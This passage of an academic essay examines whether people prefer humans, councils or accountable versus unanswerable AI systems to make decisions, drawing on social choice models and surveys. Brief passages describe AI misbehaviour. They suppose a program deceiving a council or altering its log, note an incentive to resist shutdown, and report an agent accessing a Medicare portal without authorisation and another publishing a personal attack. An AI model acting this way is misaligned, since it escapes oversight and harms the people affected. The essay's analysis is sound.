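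A resident also cannot combine any outcome she likes with any mechanism. In *Institutions and their ethical evaluation*, Pattanaik and Xu (2017) consider only the pairs of institutions and outcomes that can occur. Each institution leads to some outcome given individual preferences, and a person judging institutions compares the resulting pairs. They add two complications to the 1996 framework. People sometimes break rules, so a description of an institution must include what happens when they do, such as the penalty for an official who ignores the council. Preferences may also change after the institution is in place. Even if a country's citizens are all tolerant today and seem not to need a law protecting free speech, someone evaluating the law should consider what would happen if they became less tolerant.

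They suggest that an evaluator who is strongly averse to risk and has no probabilities for these changes should compare the worst pair that each institution might produce, then the next worst if those tie. Suppose she scores the council's pairs at 58 if residents' preferences stay the same and 50 if residents become less willing to share, and the answerable system's pairs at 64 and 45. She ranks the council higher because its worst pair scores higher.

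Hansson (1996), in *Social choice with procedural preferences*, has people compare voting patterns instead of outcomes. They can then prefer consensus, being in the majority or not having to compromise. If five councillors could adopt the same water schedule by 5 votes to 0 or by 3 to 2, a resident can prefer the unanimous vote, which she couldn't do if she ranked only schedules. Hansson argues that the more or less anti-democratic conclusions some authors draw from social choice theory depend on formal restrictions in Arrow's framework that this extension removes. Grofman and Uhlaner (1985), in *Metapreferences and the reasons for stability in social choice*, used preferences about features of the choice process to explain why voting outcomes can be stable even when majority preferences are not. Voting patterns are less useful for comparing the council with an automated system, because a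 system that sets the schedule alone produces no votes. They would apply if the town voted on who should do the rationing.

### Decisions in sequence

For a single resident $i$, the reward that Berdoz and Wattenhofer give their agent reduces to $r_i(s,d) = \mathbb{E}[u_i(s')]$, where $d$ is the action, since $a$ now stands for the actor. To include her actor preferences, a modeller can expand the state to $z = (s, a, m)$, where $a$ is whoever made the latest decision and $m$ describes their authority, for example "appointed by the council until June, and removable". The reward becomes

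$$r_i(z,d) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,u_i(s') - c_i(a', m')\,]$$

where $a'$ is the actor who takes action $d$ and $m'$ is the authority under which it does so. The reward still depends only on the next state, so the standard methods for solving Markov decision processes still apply.

By itself this change may make no difference to what an agent does. If one system takes every decision under the same authority, a penalty of 10 per decision lowers the discounted value of every policy by $10/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 when $\gamma = 0.9$, so the best policy stays the same. The penalty matters only if some action can change who decides or with what authority. Suppose the unanswerable system can permanently give the council power over itself, and would then ration as the answerable system does. This action is better under the extended reward, because the resident's utility per decision rises from 60 to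 64, but worse under outcome utility alone, which falls from 70 to 66.

Authority is hard to record because it often depends on history. Two towns may have equally full reservoirs and run identical programs, but one town's council voted to install the program, while in the other a contractor switched it on without asking. The model treats the two towns as the same unless the state includes the council's minutes or the residents' memories. The program's authority may also have expired, or the program may have obtained an extension by deceiving the council.

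The usual remedy is to carry the relevant part of the history forward in $m$. For a 90-day appointment that the council may renew once, $m$ only needs to record the days left and whether the council has renewed it. Other rules require much more. Keeping the entire history always works in principle, but with just two possible events each day, 30 days have more than a billion possible histories. $m$ must also match what happened. If the program can alter the log from which the modeller reads $m$, it can lower the recorded cost without getting anyone's permission.

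A reward of this kind cannot represent a lexical preference that extends to gambles. A gain in water outweighs any finite penalty if the chance of incurring the penalty is small enough, but the resident refuses any such chance, however small. The modeller would have to first minimise the probability of an unacceptable actor, then maximise expected utility among the policies that remain.

### Finding the costs without counting them twice

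To estimate $c$, an observer first needs the resident's outcome utilities, measured from choices in which the actor stays the same. A choice between actors then bounds the difference in their $c$ values. If she picks the unanswerable system with an outcome worth 70 over the council with one worth 58, the system's $c$ exceeds the council's by at most 12. To find the exact difference, the observer can improve the council's outcome until she is indifferent. With the values of $c$ given above, this happens at 60, so the difference is exactly 10.

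If her preference is lexical, she never reaches indifference, and an observer can infer from her choices only that the actor penalty exceeds the largest outcome gain anyone has offered her. To tell a very large penalty from an absolute refusal, the observer needs to see how she chooses between gambles. Her beliefs can also distort the estimate. Suppose the observer thinks the answerable system's rationing is worth 66 to her, but she expects a breakdown and values it at 55. She will choose the council's 58 even with no actor penalty, and the observer will wrongly infer a penalty of at least 8.

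Asking people to rate outcomes directly creates another difficulty, because their ratings may already include part of $c$. Suppose a surveyor asks the resident to rate life under the unanswerable system's schedule, and she answers 60 because she has already taken off 10 for the actor. A planner who treats this as her outcome utility and subtracts 10 again gets 50. Subtracting 2 again from her rating of 64 for the answerable system gives 62. The council, at 58, then appears to rank above the unanswerable system, which reverses her actual preference.

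The same difficulty could affect the ratings of future states that Berdoz and Wattenhofer would collect. The ratings might include an actor cost, depending on how the surveyor describes the states and who respondents assume is in charge. If respondents all assume that the same machine decides in every state, and the actor cost is fixed, the ratings of all states fall equally and their order stays the same. The ratings become misleading when some descriptions suggest that a machine decides and others suggest that a council does.

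A surveyor could avoid this by naming the council as the actor in every question about outcomes, then asking the resident to rate some of the same schedules again with the system as the actor. The difference between the two ratings estimates $c$, provided the resident accepts that nothing else has changed. If living under the unanswerable system would make her anxious or disrupt her sleep, those effects belong in $u$, not $c$.

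## What experiments show about who people want to decide

Economists' laboratory experiments come closest to the fixed-outcome test, because economists can control what each choice leads to and pay people accordingly. Their experiments on decision rights involve only human decision-makers. Research on attitudes to machines has relied mostly on surveys, which cover many more kinds of decision but leave respondents to imagine how well the machine would perform.

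### The price of a decision right

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) measured how much people value making a decision themselves, beyond what the decision earns them. One participant, the principal, could choose a project herself or delegate the choice to another, the agent. Whoever chose the project also chose how much effort to put into it, and more effort made success more likely. The principal stated the minimum effort she would require from the agent in order to delegate. At that level, she should be indifferent between keeping the decision and delegating it.

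Her answers imply two gambles. The *control lottery* contains the payoffs and probabilities she would face if she kept the decision, and the *delegation lottery* contains those she would face if she delegated at her stated minimum. In a later part of the experiment, the researchers measured her certainty equivalent for each gamble, meaning the sure payment that she considers exactly as good. If she cares only about payoffs, the two certainty equivalents should be the same. If she also values having the decision, then at the point of indifference

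$$CE(\text{control lottery}) + \text{value of the decision right} = CE(\text{delegation lottery})$$

Suppose she considers the control lottery as good as a sure 80 points and the delegation lottery as good as a sure 95. Since she was indifferent between keeping the decision and delegating it, having the decision must be worth 15 points to her. In a simpler experiment, caution might be mistaken for a love of control, since a cautious person could refuse to delegate merely because the agent's choice is riskier. Here the same person values both lotteries, so both valuations already reflect her caution. The large majority of participants put a positive value on the decision right.

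The experiment compares deciding for oneself with letting someone else decide, so it doesn't show whom people would choose if they couldn't decide themselves. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux, 2020) examined why people want to keep decisions for themselves. Its experiments in France and Japan separated the desires for independence from others, for power and for self-reliance. Participants in both countries put a significant value on control, but self-reliance was the only significant motive. This surprised the researchers, who had expected people to care about affecting others or being affected by them. If people pay to rely on themselves, and not to escape another person's choices, they may pay just as much when the alternative is a committee or a machine. In the drought town, a desire for self-reliance gives a resident no reason to prefer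 the council to either automated system, because no resident can set the water schedule alone.

### Paying for a procedure

Chlaß, Güth and Miettinen (2019), in *Purely procedural preferences*, used three games in which a proposer and a responder divide 200 units, worth 6 euros. In every game, the proposer can either split the units equally or offer the responder 180 and keep 20. Only the responder's powers differ between the games.

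- In the *dictator game*, the responder can register agreement or disagreement, but the proposer's choice takes effect either way and the proposer never learns of the response.
- In the *yes-no game*, the responder accepts or rejects without knowing which split the proposer chose. If the responder rejects, both get nothing.
- In the *ultimatum game*, the responder can accept one split and reject the other. Rejection again leaves both with nothing.

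Neither split gives the responder less than the proposer, so the responder has little reason to reject out of self-interest or resentment. Chlaß and colleagues examined the leading economic models of social preferences, in which people care about money, equality, kindness, guilt or fair chances. All predict that someone who acts the same way in two of these games, and is sure the other player will too, is indifferent between the games.

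The participants were 352 undergraduates at the University of Jena in Germany. Of these, 186 compared the yes-no game with the ultimatum game, and 166 compared the dictator game with the ultimatum game. Each participant made decisions for both roles in both games before learning which role was hers. The computer would then pick one of the two games with equal probability, but she could offer to pay 5 units (15 cents) to guarantee the game she preferred. A draw decided whether her offer or her partner's counted. She also guessed how many of four randomly chosen participants had made a particular choice, and earned 3 euros if she was right.

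The actions and guesses of 140 participants met the conditions for indifference, but 59 per cent of these participants said they preferred one game, and 21 per cent were willing to pay for it.

| Preference | Participants who faced this choice | Stated the preference | Would pay for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator game over ultimatum game | 60 | 35 (58%) | 15 (25%) |
| Ultimatum game over dictator game | 60 | 4 (7%) | 2 (3%) |
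| Yes-no game over ultimatum game | 80 | 27 (34%) | 11 (14%) |
| Ultimatum game over yes-no game | 80 | 17 (21%) | 2 (3%) |

Some of these preferences might still be about money. A proposer who thinks that each responder has a 5 per cent chance of rejecting an equal split will guess that all four accept, because that is the most likely result. She therefore counts as expecting the same outcome in both games, although she expects to earn 5 units less in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game. Her belief is plausible, since 4 of the 83 responders in those sessions rejected an equal split. But it explains the stated preferences better than the decisions to pay. Paying costs 5 units and raises the probability of her preferred game only from a half to one, so she gains an average of 2.5 units in return. Unless she is very averse to risk, paying makes sense only if she expects a rejection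 rate above 10 per cent.

Responders who accept every proposal run no such risk. Of the 25 responders who met the conditions and compared the dictator game with the ultimatum game, 7 preferred the dictator game and 3 preferred the ultimatum game. Of the 10 who had a preference, 7 would pay for it. These numbers are too small to show how common such preferences are.

To find out whether participants had moral reasons for their choices, the researchers gave them a standard test of moral judgement, in which they read two stories and rated 24 arguments about whether the main character had acted rightly. Some arguments appealed to rewards, intentions or social expectations, and others to equal rights. Participants who relied more on equal rights were more likely to choose the yes-no game, which gives each player two options, or the ultimatum game, in which the responder can take account of the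 proposal. This suggests that the choices were not simply mistakes.

Participants preferred the dictator game for a different reason. Of all those who chose it, 24 proposers and 18 responders said it was more efficient. Chlaß and colleagues conclude that people give up a veto if they expect it to make no difference and can still voice their opinion. The responder's veto in the ultimatum game resembles the drought town council's power to replace a schedule it has seen. The experiment gives good evidence that some people care how a procedure distributes powers, but it doesn't show that they generally want more checks on whoever decides.

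The stakes were small, and all the participants were students at one university. The players were also the same whichever game they played, so the experiment concerns what an actor may do, not who or what the actor is.

### When the machine is better and cheaper

In nine studies published in 2018, the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found that people were averse to machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, even when the decisions turned out well. They attributed the aversion partly to a belief that machines can neither fully think nor feel.

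Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard University asked how much resistance to automation would remain if machines did the job better than people. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* summarises their working paper, *Performance or Principle* (October 2025). Friis and Riley surveyed 2,357 US adults about 940 occupations. Each respondent rated a sample of occupations twice, first for AI with its current abilities and then for an imagined AI that could do the job better than humans and at lower cost. The share of occupations in which the public supported automation rose from 30 per cent in the first rating to 58 per cent in the second.

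Friis and Riley also developed and validated a scale for *moral repugnance* towards AI, the perception that using AI in some context is inherently wrong, whatever its benefits. The scale is meant to measure concerns about human dignity, a sense of betrayal, and prohibitions that better engineering can't remove. For example, someone finds AI therapy morally repugnant if they think that leaving a grieving person with a machine betrays her, however well the machine responds, but not if they object only because it gives bad advice.

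Respondents considered some occupations morally open to AI, including clerks, transportation planners and data entry keyers, and their resistance to AI in these jobs fell as its imagined performance rose. They rejected AI in a small group of other occupations, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists, even when it was better, faster and cheaper. These jobs tend to involve caregiving, emotional labour, public speaking or spiritual leadership. Friis and Riley also compared repugnance with what AI can do. They identified "moral friction zones", such as school psychology and fraud examination, where AI is capable but people object to it, and "latent zones", such as the work of cashiers and conveyor operators, where people accept AI but it cannot yet do the job.

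If a respondent believes the machine would be better and cheaper than a human but still opposes it, her answer is stronger evidence of an actor preference than the fixed-outcome test requires. A respondent who comes to support the machine may also have an actor preference. Suppose a patient dislikes being treated by a program, and would accept it over a doctor only if its treatment were worth at least 10 units more to her. She opposes the program when the difference is 5 units and supports it when the difference is 15. Friis and Riley would count her initial resistance as performance-based because she dropped it when performance improved, yet she would choose the doctor if the two performed equally well. A survey could identify patients like her by adding a third rating, for AI that is exactly as good and as expensive as a human.

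The division into performance and principle also leaves a large group unexplained. Even with superior AI, the public didn't support automation in 42 per cent of the occupations, or about 395 of them, but Friis and Riley describe the morally off-limits group as small. Respondents may have been reluctant about the others because they had large but finite actor costs, doubted that AI could perform so well, or worried about workers losing their jobs, which is an outcome preference. The percentages also don't measure how far opinion moved within each occupation, so one that narrowly crosses the line for support counts as much as one in which opinion reverses completely.

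Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, asked 197 people to explain such judgements in their own words. One group judged AI in five professional roles, including lawyer and elementary school teacher, and the other judged five AI personal health tools, such as a lifestyle coach. For each, participants said whether it should be developed, why, and what would change their mind. The researchers had a language model sort the answers into cost-benefit reasoning, which concerns expected results, and rule-based reasoning, which concerns whether an action is right in itself. They checked its classifications against 100 answers that human annotators had classified.

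Participants used rule-based reasoning more often when they rejected a use, and their rules included the need for a human to provide empathy or interaction. This is consistent with some objections not depending on performance, but people may judge first and find reasons afterwards. "A teacher must be human" can also be shorthand for a prediction that children learn better from people, in which case the objection should disappear if a machine taught them just as well.

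### Which decisions people would hand over

Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, tried to predict which uses of AI people accept. They showed 589 US adults 12 uses each from a list of 100, ranging from thanking an AI assistant to letting AI determine criminal sentences. Respondents marked whether they thought each use was risky, dishonest or unnatural, whether it benefited somebody, and whether it involved a loss of accountability, then rated how acceptable it was on a seven-point scale. On average, about 70 people judged each use.

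The five qualities predicted the average acceptability of a use very accurately, even when the researchers fitted their model without that use. Since several qualities contributed, approval ratings alone can't show whether people object to an AI because they expect harm, because it seems unnatural, or because nobody would be accountable for it.

Opinions also depend on how much discretion the machine has. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes making a moral decision from checking compliance with one. For example, people at a clothing company might decide not to use forced labour, then have AI check whether suppliers comply. Across five studies, consumers rated AI in such roles more positively than they rated humans. They often attributed ulterior motives to the human checkers and thought that AI had none.

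This reverses the preference that Bigman and Gray found, which suggests that many people don't rank humans and machines the same way for every decision. The preference for AI checkers also seems largely instrumental. Someone who favours a machine because a human inspector might take a bribe should be indifferent if the inspector were known to be equally impartial. The result seems to conflict with the moral objections to AI in fraud examination that Friis and Riley found, since detecting fraud is a standard compliance task. People may welcome AI that flags suspicious payments but object to AI that takes over the whole job, including the decision whom to accuse. This explanation is only a conjecture, because the surveys asked different questions, one about a checker's role and the other about automating an occupation.

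Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, compared different degrees of human control more directly by asking about military decisions. They surveyed 9,000 people in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States about six uses of AI. In two of them AI supports a human's decision, in two it acts with a human in the loop, and in two it acts autonomously. One use in each pair involves lethal force.

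Support for military AI was higher for non-lethal uses than for lethal ones, and it fell as automation increased. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in all nine countries. The researchers also measured principled opposition to lethal autonomy, the view that letting machines make life-and-death decisions without human control is morally unacceptable. This view was related to opposition to fully autonomous lethal force but not broadly to support across the six uses. Belief that AI is beneficial predicted overall support most strongly, followed by hawkish views on foreign policy. Respondents who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of military AI, perhaps because some considered it a strategic necessity.

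Anyone who thinks machines must never decide whom to kill has already rejected fully autonomous lethal force, so the relation between the two views is almost true by definition. The same conviction had very little to do with views of military AI in general, which is more informative. People who hold it seem to object to a particular kind of decision, much as a patient may let a program renew prescriptions but not withdraw treatment. Support also fell as automation increased, but this is harder to interpret because the survey didn't hold outcomes fixed. Respondents may have expected an autonomous weapon to kill more civilians. Jungherr and colleagues cite earlier work in which some opposition to such weapons was a moral conviction and some depended on how well people expected the weapons to work.

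In everyday matters, people often want to delegate the work but keep the final decision. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before, asking each about one task from each of nine areas of life, drawn from a set of 45. Respondents were more willing to automate communication and travel than tasks involving physical health, mental health or professional work. They wanted more automation if they trusted the AI agent more or expected it to save them money, and less if they feared losing personal fulfilment. In their written answers, respondents often favoured what the researchers call *bounded autonomy*, in which AI carries out much of a task while a human stays involved, oversees it or has the final say.

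A traveller who lets an agent find flights but approves the booking herself may want to correct its mistakes, or may simply want to make the decision. Either motive could explain her answer without any preference between two actors who might decide for her. Workers expressed similar wishes about their jobs in a study of 844 occupational tasks described by Wheeler and colleagues. They most often preferred an equal partnership with AI, and for nearly half of the tasks they wanted more human agency than experts considered technically necessary. However, the experts judged what the tasks required, and workers may have expected worse results than the experts did.

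### Whether respondents believe the premise

A respondent may reject the AI because she doubts it will perform as well as promised. The survey will count her answer as an objection of principle, so it tends to overstate how many people object on principle.

A patient may also accept that a program diagnoses more accurately on average but still expect her own doctor to do better with her unusual history. Wheeler and colleagues cite research in which people resisted medical AI partly because they feared that it would neglect their unique circumstances. To hold the outcome fixed for such a patient, researchers would have to specify that the program performs at least as well for patients like her.

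For some occupations, it isn't clear what the premise means. An AI can outperform a data entry keyer by making fewer errors, but it is much less clear what outperforming a priest would mean. Someone who goes to confession may want another person to hear her. If being heard by a person is part of the outcome, a machine can't produce the same outcome, and the fixed-outcome test doesn't apply. A relationship with the worker may also be part of what people receive from other clergy, therapists and childcare workers. The presence of these occupations on the off-limits list is therefore weaker evidence about who should make decisions than a similar result for judges or tax officials would be.

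Researchers can reduce the problem by measuring beliefs after stating the premise. Chlaß and colleagues did something similar by paying participants for accurate guesses and separately analysing those who expected the same outcome in both games. For AI, a researcher could let respondents watch a program and a human solve the same cases, then pay them for accurately predicting how each would do on new ones. Only the choices of people who predicted equal performance would count as evidence of an actor preference. This method is imperfect, as the proposer who still feared a 5 per cent chance of rejection shows, but it is more reliable than asking people to take the premise on trust.

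### Whether attitudes survive use

People may also change their minds once they have used a system. Eriksson and colleagues found that people with more personal experience of AI judged its uses more acceptable, and Wheeler and colleagues found that people who had already used AI for a task wanted more of that task automated. Using AI may have made them more favourable, but they may equally have tried it because they already favoured it. Both surveys questioned people only once, so neither can distinguish between these explanations.

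A better test would use cases in which someone else chooses the system. If a hospital introduced a triage program in a randomly chosen half of its wards, researchers could compare patients' attitudes in both groups of wards before and after. Patients with the program might come to accept it because they saw it work, which would suggest that their earlier resistance was instrumental. They might also get used to it without deciding that their original objection was wrong.

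Experience with algorithms does not always make people more willing to accept them. According to Wheeler and colleagues, classic experiments found that people relied less on algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when the algorithms still outperformed humans. They also report that in other studies, people gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to a person's. If a machine produces better outcomes overall, reluctance to forgive its mistakes could be an actor preference, or it could come from a false belief that the machine will keep getting worse results than a person would.

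Stated attitudes may also weaken when people have to give something up to act on them. In the experiment by Chlaß and colleagues, 83 of the 140 participants who should have been indifferent stated a preference, but only 30 offered 15 cents to act on it. The other 53 may still have had a real preference that was worth less than 15 cents to them. But the gap is a reason not to infer a large actor cost from a large percentage in an opinion survey. For example, a resident who tells a pollster that humans should ration water may change her answer when she learns that she would get a litre less a day.

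### Human and accountable are different properties

Most of these surveys compare a human with a machine, and people tend to picture humans in positions that come with oversight. A professional board can revoke a therapist's licence, and an employer can dismiss a childcare worker. A survey question about AI may not mention who could correct the AI or switch it off. If respondents imagine that nobody could, their preference for the human may be a preference for someone accountable.

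This can be misleading. Suppose a patient loses 4 units of welfare if the decision-maker is a machine, 20 if the decision-maker is unaccountable, and 24 if both apply.

| Who chooses the treatment | Answerable to others | Answerable to no one |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0 | 20 |
| Program | 4 | 24 |

The usual survey question asks the patient to compare "a doctor" with "an AI program", so the surveyor can't tell what kind of doctor or program she has in mind. If she thinks of an ordinary doctor and a program beyond anyone's control, her answer will reflect a difference of 24, and a reader might conclude that she strongly dislikes machines. If she thinks of a program that the hospital can override, the difference is only 4. If the choice were between that program and a doctor whom no board or court could hold to account, she would prefer the program.

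The survey by Eriksson and colleagues asked about accountability explicitly, and the answers helped predict how acceptable respondents found each use, which suggests that people do think about accountability. But respondents ticked the qualities of each use shortly before rating its acceptability, so a general dislike of a use could have affected both answers. The researchers checked whether supporters and opponents of a use perceived its qualities similarly, and tested the prediction again with measures that gave both groups equal influence. These checks address bias in the ratings but can't show that making a system more accountable would make it more acceptable. The item "It reduces accountability" is also ambiguous. A respondent who ticks it for AI sentencing may mean that a convicted person can't appeal, that the judge can blame the software, or that no one can punish a machine.

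Jungherr and colleagues varied how much authority the human keeps, which is closer to varying accountability but still not the same. They point out that a human who is formally in the loop may be unable to understand the system, monitor it in real time or intervene. An officer with two seconds to approve each target hardly controls the weapon, although it would be accurate to tell survey respondents that it has a human in the loop. Conversely, a weapon that selects targets by itself might belong to an army whose commanders must answer to a court for every strike, so people can be accountable for a system as a whole without controlling each decision.

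Nyilasy and colleagues cite studies in which people's acceptance of algorithms depended on transparency and on safeguards in how organisations governed them. Wheeler and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations led people to follow an AI's recommendations more often, particularly when the advice was wrong, but did not make their joint decisions more accurate. In a study of 248 people using an AI agent for everyday tasks, users' involvement in carrying out the plan affected their trust. In scenario surveys about healthcare, people accepted AI more readily when it assisted professionals than when it replaced them.

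These results show that oversight and explanation affect people's attitudes, but not that people value accountability when accuracy is the same. An explanation can make someone trust a recommendation without giving her any means to challenge it. A user who takes part in a task may prevent errors, so her involvement changes the outcome she expects. When an AI assists a doctor, a human is both in charge and accountable, so patients could prefer this arrangement for either reason.

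An experiment to separate the two properties would need all four actors in the table, equally accurate, and checks that participants believed they were equally accurate. Researchers could randomly assign residents of a town to versions of a water system with identical schedules, some set by a human official and some by a program. For half of each group, a council could demand reasons for a schedule, reverse it, and remove the official or program that set it. Residents would then say how much water they would give up to move to another version. If the council's powers made the same difference under the official as under the program, those powers would account for the preference. If residents preferred the official to the program with or without the council's powers, they would be objecting to the machine itself.

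Keeping the outcomes equal would be the difficult part, because appeals and reversals normally change decisions. The researchers would have to include only powers that the council never needs to use, or make the schedules equally good after every reversal. Powers that never change anything may also be worth less to people. In the dictator and ultimatum games, among people who expected the veto to make no difference, most of those with a preference chose to do without it, although they still had a way to register disagreement. A town might give up the council's power to reverse schedules if it were certain that the program would always ration well, but insist on that power as soon as it had any doubt.

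## Why people object to agents that answer to no one

Some residents might object to having no power to overrule their town's water system, even if the town was certain that the system would always ration well. They could argue that nobody would be to blame if the system wronged someone, that unchecked power harms the people who live under it, or that rationing well doesn't give the system a right to ration. These arguments are independent, and each relies on different parts of accountability.

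### The parts of accountability

An actor is fully accountable when people can demand reasons from it, correct its decisions, penalise it and remove it. Many actors face only some of these powers. A jury doesn't explain its verdict, but an appeal court can overturn it. A central banker may have to explain every change in interest rates to a parliament that can neither reverse the change nor dismiss her for it. A regulator can fine the company that owns the only water pipes into a town, but has no other company to replace it with. A mayor in her last permitted term won't face re-election, though the council may still be able to block her plans.

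Sanctions are the difficult part of holding machines accountable. A hospital can require a program to give reasons for each prescription, and can override the program or withdraw it. Adam Schiavi, a neurocritical care specialist and bioethicist, argues in Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* that an AI agent can produce reasons and simulate regret, but cannot truly bear a sanction, repair the damage or ask forgiveness. Withdrawing a program protects patients, as striking off a doctor does, but it doesn't punish the program. The threat of withdrawal might still influence a program that pursues a goal, because it can't reach the goal once switched off. But Schiavi notes that this also gives the program an incentive to resist being switched off.

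It also matters who holds these powers. If the firm that built the unaccountable water system could secretly switch it off, the system would answer to the firm, but the residents would be no better placed than before. The residents would also gain little from powers of their own if they never found out what the system had done, since people can't question or correct a decision they don't know about.

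A 2026 case in Australia involved separate complaints about harm, authority and late disclosure. In June, an AI agent run by the American company OpenAI gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and read both public and non-public files, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). There was little harm to complain about. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that, as far as the government knew, the agent had not reached any personal information, and his deputy called the impact "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The complaint about authority was that nobody had allowed the agent to read those files, and that it had carried on after the portal refused its requests. That complaint would stand even if every file had been trivial. The complaint about late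 disclosure was about the company rather than the agent. OpenAI learnt of the access in August but told the government only on 10 September, in an email to a publicly available address, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October.

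Kwon said that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He also agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent its email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Australian officials could not ask for an explanation or protect the portal for twelve weeks, and OpenAI partly controlled how long this lasted. Both OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that companies could decide for themselves whether to report such incidents, according to LBC's *Australia to create regulator after OpenAI agents broke into a government website*.

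Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes documents in which the agency that runs the portal rated the incident as low in impact, but Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive of Australia's "extreme concern". Fear of more serious harm might explain that concern, since the harm done can't. In November, he said that the direct implications had been minor but that there might be more serious ones in other areas. At least part of the complaint about authority may therefore have been instrumental.

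### Someone to blame

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that machines that learn can do things for which nobody is responsible. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow similarly argued that if an autonomous weapon committed an atrocity, it could be unfair to hold the programmer, the commanding officer or the weapon itself responsible. Their reasoning extends to other decisions made by autonomous systems.

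1. When a decision seriously wrongs someone, there should be somebody whom others can fairly blame for it.
2. It is fair to blame a person for a decision only if she could have foreseen it and had enough control over it.
3. The designers and users of a learning machine sometimes lack this foresight and control.
4. Nobody can fairly blame the machine itself.
5. So when such a machine decides, there may be nobody whom others can fairly blame.
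6. People therefore have a reason to object to letting it decide.

Christian List and Philip Pettit propose three conditions for holding an agent responsible, which bear on the fourth premise. The agent must face a choice between good and bad or right and wrong, be able to understand and judge the options, and have the control to choose between them. Dai (2024) argues in *Beyond Personhood* that AI systems don't meet this standard. A language model might represent the judgement that one action is better than another without being able to act on it. This doubt about control is less convincing for an agent that works through a website on its own and selects each step. It is harder to say whether such an agent understands its options as right or wrong. Sparrow had a different reason for the fourth premise. He thought that punishment requires a capacity to suffer and that machines lack this capacity.

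The main objection is to the second premise. Many legal systems make the owner of a dangerous animal pay for injuries it causes even if she was careful, because she chose to take a known kind of risk. Designers who release a learning machine know that it will sometimes do things they did not predict, and that may be enough to hold them liable. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the Australian government accepted a recommendation after the Medicare incident that agencies consider criminal law reforms, such as a "failure to prevent" offence. It would apply to companies that develop a model that engages in harmful conduct, if they do not take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. As described, the offence would not require anyone to have foreseen the particular act.

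List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) compares machines with corporations. A company can cause a disaster through many small decisions, none of which would justify blaming the employee who made it. Courts can respond by holding the company itself responsible. List suggests that machines might also qualify as responsible agents one day. Until they do, he would allow them to make high-stakes decisions only if someone has agreed in advance to accept liability.

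Defenders of the argument can reply that liability isn't the same as blame. Suppose a company takes every reasonable step, but its triage program still turns away a patient who should have been treated. She would receive compensation under strict liability. But the proposed offence wouldn't apply, and nobody would have done anything wrong, even though the decision wronged her. The comparison with corporations doesn't remove this difficulty. A convicted company loses money and its directors may lose their jobs, while a program owns nothing and has no colleagues who might feel ashamed of it.

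Schiavi would close the gap with what he calls a *human-of-record*, a publicly named person who authorises an agent to do certain things and remains answerable for it even if it does other things. This person must also have the power to stop the agent. She can't complain that it is unfair to hold her responsible for something she didn't foresee, because she accepted the role knowing this could happen. Similarly, a ship's captain answers for what the crew does while she sleeps. A human-of-record would also help where someone is to blame but nobody can find them. Schiavi describes an agent that published a personal attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software library. The human responsible for the agent contacted Shambaugh, but only anonymously.

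If this solution works, the argument from responsibility counts only against machine decisions for which nobody has agreed to answer. In the drought town, the councillors could agree to answer for the system they can suspend and reverse. Residents could blame whoever switched on the unanswerable system, but nobody could now fairly accept responsibility for its next decision, because nobody can prevent that decision. If the system is still running after the people who installed it have died, there may be nobody left to blame.

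### Power that nobody can check

Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) discusses a slave whose kindly master lets him do what he wants but could interfere at any time. Pettit considers the slave unfree because everything he does depends on the master's continuing goodwill. Pettit calls this condition *domination*, and it suggests an argument against unaccountable machines.

1. An agent dominates a person if it can interfere with her choices and she has no control over how it uses that power.
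2. Domination injures a person even if the agent uses its power well or never uses it.
3. A system that no one can question or overrule has this kind of power over the residents whose water it rations.
4. So it injures them, however well it rations.

Residents can't control the drought either, and it takes more water from them than any rationing system would, yet nobody thinks the weather dominates them. People also depend on experts whose work they can't check, such as anaesthetists, and rarely think this wrongs them. Critics can therefore argue that people dislike unchecked power because someone might misuse it.

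Pettit answers the example of the weather by saying that nature limits what people can do without subjecting them to anyone's will. This answer helps only if the water system is more like a master than a drought. As Dai reports, List and Pettit count something as an agent if it represents its surroundings, has goals for how they should be, and acts when its surroundings don't match those goals. By that test, even a simple robot is an agent, and so is the water system, but a drought isn't. A critic could still insist that domination requires a will in some richer sense, which a robot lacks. But somebody must have installed the system, and if the residents had no say in this, they were subject to the unchecked power of the people who installed it, whether or not a robot can have such a will.

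The anaesthetist is a weaker counterexample. Her patient can usually refuse the operation, ask for someone else or complain to a medical board, so he has some control over her power even though he can't judge her skill. If he could do none of these things, some people would say that he suffers an injury even if she treats him perfectly, and others that he is merely lucky to have a good anaesthetist. They disagree about the second premise itself, and more examples like this are unlikely to settle it. The participants who gave up a veto in the laboratory games apparently didn't consider lacking one much of an injury, but they were dividing six euros, whereas the master in Pettit's example controls a person's whole life.

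Another difficulty is that a resident has hardly any control over the council. She has one vote in a hundred, and the other 99 voters can elect councillors she detests. If domination meant a lack of individual control, every government would dominate its citizens. Pettit holds that people avoid domination by the state if they share control over it equally and can contest its decisions. If residents can vote the councillors out, the council's power to reverse the answerable system's schedules gives them this kind of shared control over the system.

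### The right to decide

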